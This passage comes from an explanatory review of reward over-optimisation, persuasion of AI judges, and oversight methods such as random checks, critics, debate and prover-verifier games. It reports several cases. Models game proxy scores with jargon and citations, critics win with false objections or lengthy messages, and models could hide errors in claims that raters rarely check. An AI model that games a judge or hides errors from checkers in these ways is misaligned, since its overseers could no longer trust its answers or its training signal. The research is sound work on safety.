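α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is zero. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but below about 2,000 comparisons extra data hardly helped. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

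Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

rise in quality per point of proxy score = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, two thirds of a point of quality. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but quality still rises. Quality can fall only if the scorer's errors favour particular kinds of answer, as when a bonus for length exceeds what the extra length is worth. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

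*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error of the same size on every answer does no harm, because the scorer still ranks the answers correctly. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale to find out how much more preference data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory,

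largest gain in quality ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(p × M))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(p × M), the data cannot support further optimisation, and pushing on risks making answers worse.

The best gains in their experiments grew roughly with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to it, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. Under either formula, each extra comparison adds less than the one before.

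Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Neither study used human labels, and both treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they measured only how far a scorer diverges from the source of its labels. Neither measured the second gap, between raters' verdicts and correctness, which Wen and colleagues did measure in their trial.

Training a model against a proxy reward may not raise the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained this way began using more citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

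Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A length correction during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

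### What sways reward models and AI judges

Human raters can have only a slight preference for long answers, and so can some reward models. In Wu's experiments, a reward model trained on the original labels scored longer responses slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.16. When half the labels were wrong, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.39, which suggests that a reward model relies on length when it has little else to learn from. But the ordinary correlation was only 0.15, so the size of this effect depends on the measure.

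Confident and authoritative wording can also raise scores. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that adding persuasive language to wrong mathematics solutions raised AI judges' scores by up to 8%. Naboulsi's preference model, which counted citations without checking them, shows how a scorer could reward the appearance of authority.

Wu tested whether fifteen AI judges would notice a swapped choice by telling each one that it had made the opposite choice and asking it to explain. Nine judges accepted the swap at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The judges had an advantage over the crowdworkers because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning from the earlier answer and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

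The judges did much worse under pressure. When the user said the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge switched its verdict 91% of the time. An AI judge in feedback training usually gives one verdict and nobody argues back, so this result applies more to a judge that discusses its verdict with someone.

The most detailed evidence on what persuades AI judges comes from law. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with different reasoning settings) decided who should win. Each advocate model argued for both sides across the cases, so if only the merits mattered, each should have won about half the time. The stronger advocate in a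 pair typically won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the pair each judge treated most unequally, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

A stronger advocate may deserve to win if it finds better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but it won only about 57% of decisions on average. The judges were also usually easier to sway in US cases than in Irish ones, where the models probably know less of the law. Both results suggest that legal content plays some part in persuasion, but neither shows how much of the advocates' advantage came from form.

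Formal structure affected the judges differently. When the two sides made different numbers of arguments, the four Qwen set-ups chose the side with more arguments 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the side with fewer about 56% of the time. A model trained against one of the Qwen judges might therefore learn to split its case into more points, while a model trained against Gemini 3 Pro might learn to combine them.

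A judge that seems hard to persuade may just be deciding at random. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least affected by the quality of the advocates, but it changed its decision 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties. The other judges changed theirs 11% to 38% of the time.

In another test, the judges first decided each case without arguments and then saw one argument for the opposite side. Large commercial models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of cases, and the other models in 29% to 93%. This test is closer to feedback training, where a judge often reads a justification from the same model that wrote the answer and nothing from the other side.

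Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare the advocates' arguments. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. The judges therefore seem to respond to something the graduates did not value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak standard for evaluating the judges. Since these cases have no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether the people or the models were better at rejecting bad arguments.

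### Changing the receiver

Developers can change what a judge sees or how it reaches a score. A reference answer gives the judge information that the sender does not control. The judge only has to decide whether two answers match, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer should matter much less. Wen and colleagues' control experiment, which rewarded true correctness, is consistent with this. But developers need to know the right answer, and if they do, a program can often make the comparison instead. An AI judge with a reference is most useful when a correct answer can take many forms, such as an explanation in the model's own words. It may still approve a correct conclusion based on faulty reasoning.

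Another defence is to show the judge only the answer, without the justification. On questions with two options, training can then change only which option the model picks. Suppose the judge favours the right option on 72% of questions when it sees no justification, and the model starts out right 85% of the time. A model trained to the optimum would always pick the option that the judge favours, so its accuracy would fall to 72%. Hiding the justification stops the model from using it to make wrong answers more convincing, but it also stops the judge from learning from a better-informed model. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, arguments helped students accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and this defence would lose that benefit. An essay or a mathematical proof may also have no separate answer to show.

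In decomposed grading, the judge checks an answer against separate criteria, and a formula combines the results. Judges can be very consistent at this. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge grade ten pieces of reasoning ten times each, and the judge's repeated verdicts on the criteria agreed 98% of the time. But a biased judge can also be consistent. Over 100 pieces of reasoning, all three types of criteria were associated with a correct final answer. The paper details figures only for bonus criteria, where the correlation was only 0.28. The judge found these criteria met in 12.5% of cases for correct answers and never for incorrect ones.

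A formula that gives one point per criterion can also reward form over substance. Suppose three criteria test whether an essay's claims are right and seven test its structure, sources and tone. A polished essay with wrong claims scores 7, while a plain essay with correct claims that meets only two of the other criteria scores 5. Developers could avoid this by giving no credit for form until the essay meets the criteria on substance, but training would then concentrate on whatever persuades the judge that the claims are right.

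Models can also learn to satisfy a criterion without doing what it is meant to measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi in 2026, in which a revised prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23% to 80% by imitating wording but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

Rewriting the criteria may not make a judge much more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting an AI judge of code quality to match expert scores for 54 repositories. Exact matches rose from 46% to 52%, a gain of three repositories. The only round that brought a clear improvement left the criteria unchanged and made the judge write its reasons before its score. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) improves the criteria automatically by testing them against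 known outcomes. The method tracks how often the judge passes work that failed, the counterpart of a rater's false positive rate.

Developers could also tell the judge to consider the sender's motives. In tests by He and colleagues, language models briefed on Bayesian persuasion accepted 42% of simple appeals from DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 73% for models without the briefing. The briefing made almost no difference when the persuader set out a full Bayesian calculation. The tests did not measure whether the briefing helped receivers reject false claims.

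Using several judges makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of one. *Judging the Judges* trained the same small model with each of five AI judges and found that the choice of judge substantially affected the results. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did beat it on tests of medical and scientific questions. Combining judges cannot remove a bias they all share, because they would agree on the wrong score.

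A judge that played no part in training can help show whether the gains are real. In *Autorubric* (2026), the training judge's average score for the model's answers rose from 0.756 to 0.795 during training, while an independent judge's average rose only from 0.772 to 0.795. Perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 with the training judge, and from 25 to 26 with the independent one. The two judges graded different samples of the model's answers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from fitting the training judge.

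## What the evaluator can change: fixed rules, checks and opposing arguments

In most of the economic models so far, the sender chooses the evidence and the rater makes the best judgment they can from it. But raters and the developers who employ them can also decide what it takes to win approval, which parts of an answer to check, and whether to bring in a second model to argue the other side. These decisions affect which justifications training rewards.

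### Setting a standard when the rater has one check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one part of what a speaker tells her. The speaker wants her to accept his request whatever the facts are, much as a model trained on approval is rewarded when a rater accepts its answer, right or wrong. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if he did well enough on average in two previous jobs, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers. Economists use the term "mechanism" for a rule that fixes in advance what she will check and how she will respond to the result.

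Suppose an applicant's score in each of two jobs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The employer wants to hire people whose scores add up to at least 1, but she can check only one score. If she ignores what applicants tell her, her best rule is to check one job and hire those who scored at least one half, which is wrong for a quarter of applicants. If she lets each applicant choose the job and hires those who can show a score of at least two thirds, she is wrong about only a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer mistakes.

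Applicants know which job went better, so their choice of which one to show gives the employer information. But because they will choose the better job, she has to require a score above one half. If the better score is 0.6, the other lies somewhere between 0 and 0.6, and the two add up to at least 1 only a third of the time. If the better score is two thirds, they do so half the time. If she kept her old standard of one half, she would again be wrong about a quarter of applicants, and every mistake would be a bad hire. A rater who asks a model for its best piece of evidence should likewise require stronger evidence than if she had picked it herself.

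An employer who reasoned correctly about each applicant would arrive at two thirds without any rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove more generally that, for claims with two parts, the speaker can respond optimally to the optimal rule in a way that makes following the rule the listener's best choice, even if nothing binds her to it. So in this setting, a fixed rule mainly helps raters who reason less well, like the many receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiments who were not sceptical enough about missing evidence.

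### One check among five claims

Now suppose an answer rests on five claims and is right only if all five are true. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are right, and the other 400 each contain one false claim. The rater has time to check one claim, and a check always exposes a false claim.

If she picks the claim at random, she catches one wrong answer in five, or 80, and the other 320 pass. An answer that passes is then right with probability 600/920, or about 65%. This is enough for a rater with an approval threshold of 50%, but not for one with a threshold of 80%. Each further check catches another 80 wrong answers, which raises the probability to about 79% after three checks and 88% after four. The stricter rater therefore has to check four of the five claims before she can approve an answer.

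Most raters would check the claim that looked most doubtful rather than pick one at random. This works well until the model learns their habits. Suppose 240 of the wrong answers contain a wrong number and the other 160 errors are spread evenly over the remaining four claims.

| Rule for the single check | Wrong answers caught at first | Caught after the model adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the number | 240 | 0 |
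| Check the number half the time, otherwise one of the other claims at random | 140 | 50 |
| Check any of the five claims at random | 80 | 80 |

A model can often choose where to put an error, because a wrong figure and a wrong step can lead to the same wrong total. If a rater always checks the figure, training will favour wrong answers with a correct figure and a mistake elsewhere. Her false positive rate then rises from 40% to 100%, because every figure she checks is correct. If she checks some claims more often than others, the model gains by moving its errors to the claim she checks least. Checking each claim with equal probability therefore catches the most errors from a model that has adapted. She has to choose the claim at random after the model has written its answer, or the model could use her choice to place the error elsewhere.

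No other way of using one check does better, as long as the rater approves every right answer. Suppose five wrong answers each differ from a right answer in a single, different claim. The model can present all five exactly as it would present the right answer. Whichever claim the rater checks, at least four of the wrong answers pass. Glazer and Rubinstein use the two-claim version of this argument, which they call the L-principle, to calculate the fewest mistakes possible under any rule.

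The model can weaken a random check by dividing its answer into more claims. If one claim is false, checking one claim at random catches the error 10% of the time when there are ten claims, compared with 20% when there are five. A rater can counter this by asking for only the few claims that the answer depends on.

Random checks are not always best. In the hiring example, an employer who asked for both scores and tossed a coin to decide which one to verify would misjudge a quarter of applicants, because any unqualified applicant could report one score honestly, exaggerate the other, and get the job half the time. One strong score is good evidence that an applicant is qualified, so the employer does better by asking for only that. In the example with five claims, one true claim chosen by the model is no evidence that the answer is right, because every wrong answer contains four true claims.

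Glazer and Rubinstein also analyse a case between these two, which we can describe as an answer with three sources. The answer is right if at least two of the sources support it, and each source does so half the time, independently of the others. The best rule that doesn't use chance misjudges a quarter of answers. If the rater asks the model to name two supporting sources and tosses a coin to decide which one to read, she never rejects a right answer. Wrong answers with one supporting source pass half the time, so she misjudges 3/16 of answers, or about 19%.

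### Why a rater might need to bind herself

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener cannot punish a speaker whose claim turns out to be false. Under that assumption, a single random check gives the model no incentive to be honest, because a wrong answer with one false claim among five still wins approval 80% of the time, while admitting doubt earns no reward. As in the earlier example of fabricated citations, developers can create an incentive by penalising the false claims that raters catch. With one check among five claims, the penalty has to be more than four times the reward for approval.

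Once the model stops presenting wrong answers as right, checks find nothing. As in the costly-check example, a rater who decides case by case whether to check will then skip checks that aren't worth the effort, and the model can go back to hiding false claims. Developers can prevent this by committing to a rate of checks in advance and paying raters for checks that find nothing. The model's honesty depends on these checks, even though developers may be tempted to cut them as waste.

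### Whether rival senders reveal more

Instead of checking more herself, a rater can hear from someone with an interest in exposing errors. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. When the parties can verify what they reveal, a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, because unraveling can bring out the facts without it. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though it works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

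In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) restate one of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known. Two models that argue for opposite answers seem to meet this condition, since one of them always gains from proof of the truth.

The result depends on the senders being able to show everything. In the earlier example, a model picked two favourable facts from ten, and a rater with an 80% threshold who took them for a random draw approved 85% of wrong answers. If an opponent can also show her two facts, it can find two unfavourable ones for nearly every answer, right or wrong. She then sees at most two favourable facts against two unfavourable ones, puts the chance that the answer is right at 50% or less, and rejects it. Her false approvals almost disappear, but she also rejects nearly all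 the right answers.

A calibrated rater can also be almost certain that an answer is right when the opponent cannot find two unfavourable facts, which happens for 15% of right answers. But to approve most of the right answers, she needs to see more of the ten facts, so letting both sides show more facts matters as much as having two sides.

Competition can also reduce what senders reveal. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given patient with probability 20%. Half the patients always buy the drug that seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company decides whether to let patients find out how well its own drug would work for them. The companies' market shares are:

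| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| Company 1 reveals everything | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent. If they had agreed on a joint policy, they would have revealed everything and sold more. The patients who always buy resemble raters who must pick one of two answers, and the other patients resemble raters who may reject both.

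The result reverses if each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works. Each would then gain by exposing the other, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that any sender can, alone, bring about any possible outcome that is more informative than the current one. Under this condition, and leaving aside equilibria in which senders randomise, competing senders never reveal strictly less than they would if they cooperated.

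A comparison of two chatbots' answers usually fails this condition, because each model defends only its own answer. A critic whose task is to find errors in another model's answer comes closer to meeting it. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no sender can obscure another's information with useless messages, and a rater with three minutes cannot rely on that assumption.

Limited attention can also help. Jain and Whitmeyer study a receiver who picks one of two senders and must spend effort equal to k × (change in belief)² to learn about either. When k is between zero and one half, there is no equilibrium in which both senders offer full information. Suppose both did when attention took no effort. A sender with a wrong answer would lose immediately. If it instead left a small chance that its answer was right, the receiver would go on to examine the rival's answer and might find that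 one certainly wrong.

When k is above one half, full information from both senders is an equilibrium for priors between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). That range is 25% to 75% for k = 1 and 12.5% to 87.5% for k = 2. The receiver now wants to look closely at only one answer. If the sender of that answer withholds information, she can learn from the other sender instead, so the first sender gains nothing by withholding it.

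However, the receiver makes little use of this openness. With k = 1 and a prior of 50% for each answer, she studies one answer until she is 75% or 25% sure of it, and chooses a right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if she knew everything. An equilibrium also always exists in which neither sender reveals anything and she does not look.

### What an opponent adds to a check

In AI safety research, debate means that two models argue over an answer before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check without help.

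In the example of five claims, suppose a critic finds and names the false claim in 90% of wrong answers, and the rater uses her single check on the claim the critic names. She then catches 360 of the 400 wrong answers instead of 80, and an answer that passes is right with probability 600/640, or about 94%. When the critic objects to a true claim, the rater's check shows that the objection is mistaken.

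If the judge accepts the critic's objections without checking them, the critic can win by objecting to everything, and its objections become cheap talk. Debate should therefore help when the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what the critic points to.

### Debate experiments before 2025

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

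Two 2024 studies repeated this contrast with language models. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. Some of the gains in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judges had not read.

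### Recent debate experiments with people and AI judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time lowered it by 1.3%. Language models given personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, and balanced the human groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The AI judges in this table had no beliefs planted in their prompts.

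| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate significantly improved the human judges' accuracy in the statistical sense, but they had started below chance. If debate had only made them drop their mistaken beliefs and guess, they would have reached 50%. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers out of 92 after debate, which is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. So debate corrected false beliefs, but the evidence that it led people to the truth is weaker.

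The judges who were most confident after a debate were right more often. Of the 28% who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were right. Combining several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had more room to fall. If wrong answers are defended as skilfully as right ones, a judge that relies on the arguments instead of its own knowledge will fall towards chance accuracy. Gemma-3-4B's result is consistent with this. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was statistically significant with a single adviser but not with debate.

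Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came closer to the conditions of feedback training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge then labelled it right or wrong. They compared this setup with one in which the proposer argued alone, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

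Debate clearly improved the judge's labels in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the first three, it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers that the judge rejected. The critic in these pairs was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the problem itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had verified the solution in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

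An opponent can therefore make a judge check less, much as explanations made people open fewer documents in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs cannot establish a general law, and in their data the critic had a large advantage only when the judge checked. They also found that the critic's opening message accounted for almost all the gain. Further rounds changed few verdicts, so a developer who only needs a label could stop after one critique.

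### Training against a critic

A better label does not guarantee a better model, because training reinforces answers that still fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in RLAIF, which is feedback training with an AI judge in place of human raters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its weights fixed, as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. If a share r of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver earned r and the critic earned 1 − r.

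Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more because developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. The critic adapted to the changing policy, which the frozen judge could not do.

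The success depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer messages and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model excludes this kind of drowning out. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

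Extra rounds also seem to matter more in training than in labelling. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the solver learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver answer the critic offset this.

### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can verify

Developers can also reward a model for writing solutions that are easier to check. Elasky and colleagues describe the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a small model, the verifier, evaluates them. Repeated rounds of training make the prover's solutions more legible, meaning easier for a weaker reader to follow and check. This reverses the incentive to obscure, because the prover earns no reward for a correct solution that the verifier cannot follow.

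Training a model on a verifier's approval can also make it less accurate. Suppose a model can solve 80 problems out of 100, but the verifier can follow its solutions to only 65. The training doesn't reward the other 15 correct solutions, so the model may replace them with simpler, wrong ones that look right to the verifier, and its accuracy could fall to 65%. The loss is smaller if the verifier improves during training, and larger if the developer wants the model to solve problems far beyond the verifier's ability.

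Elasky and colleagues note that these games optimise for legible reasoning, not for true conclusions. This matters because, in Wen and colleagues' trial, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and easier to follow. Legible reasoning protects a rater only if the verifier catches false steps as well as confusing ones.

Later work has not settled whether checkers can keep up with stronger models. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For the same gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.
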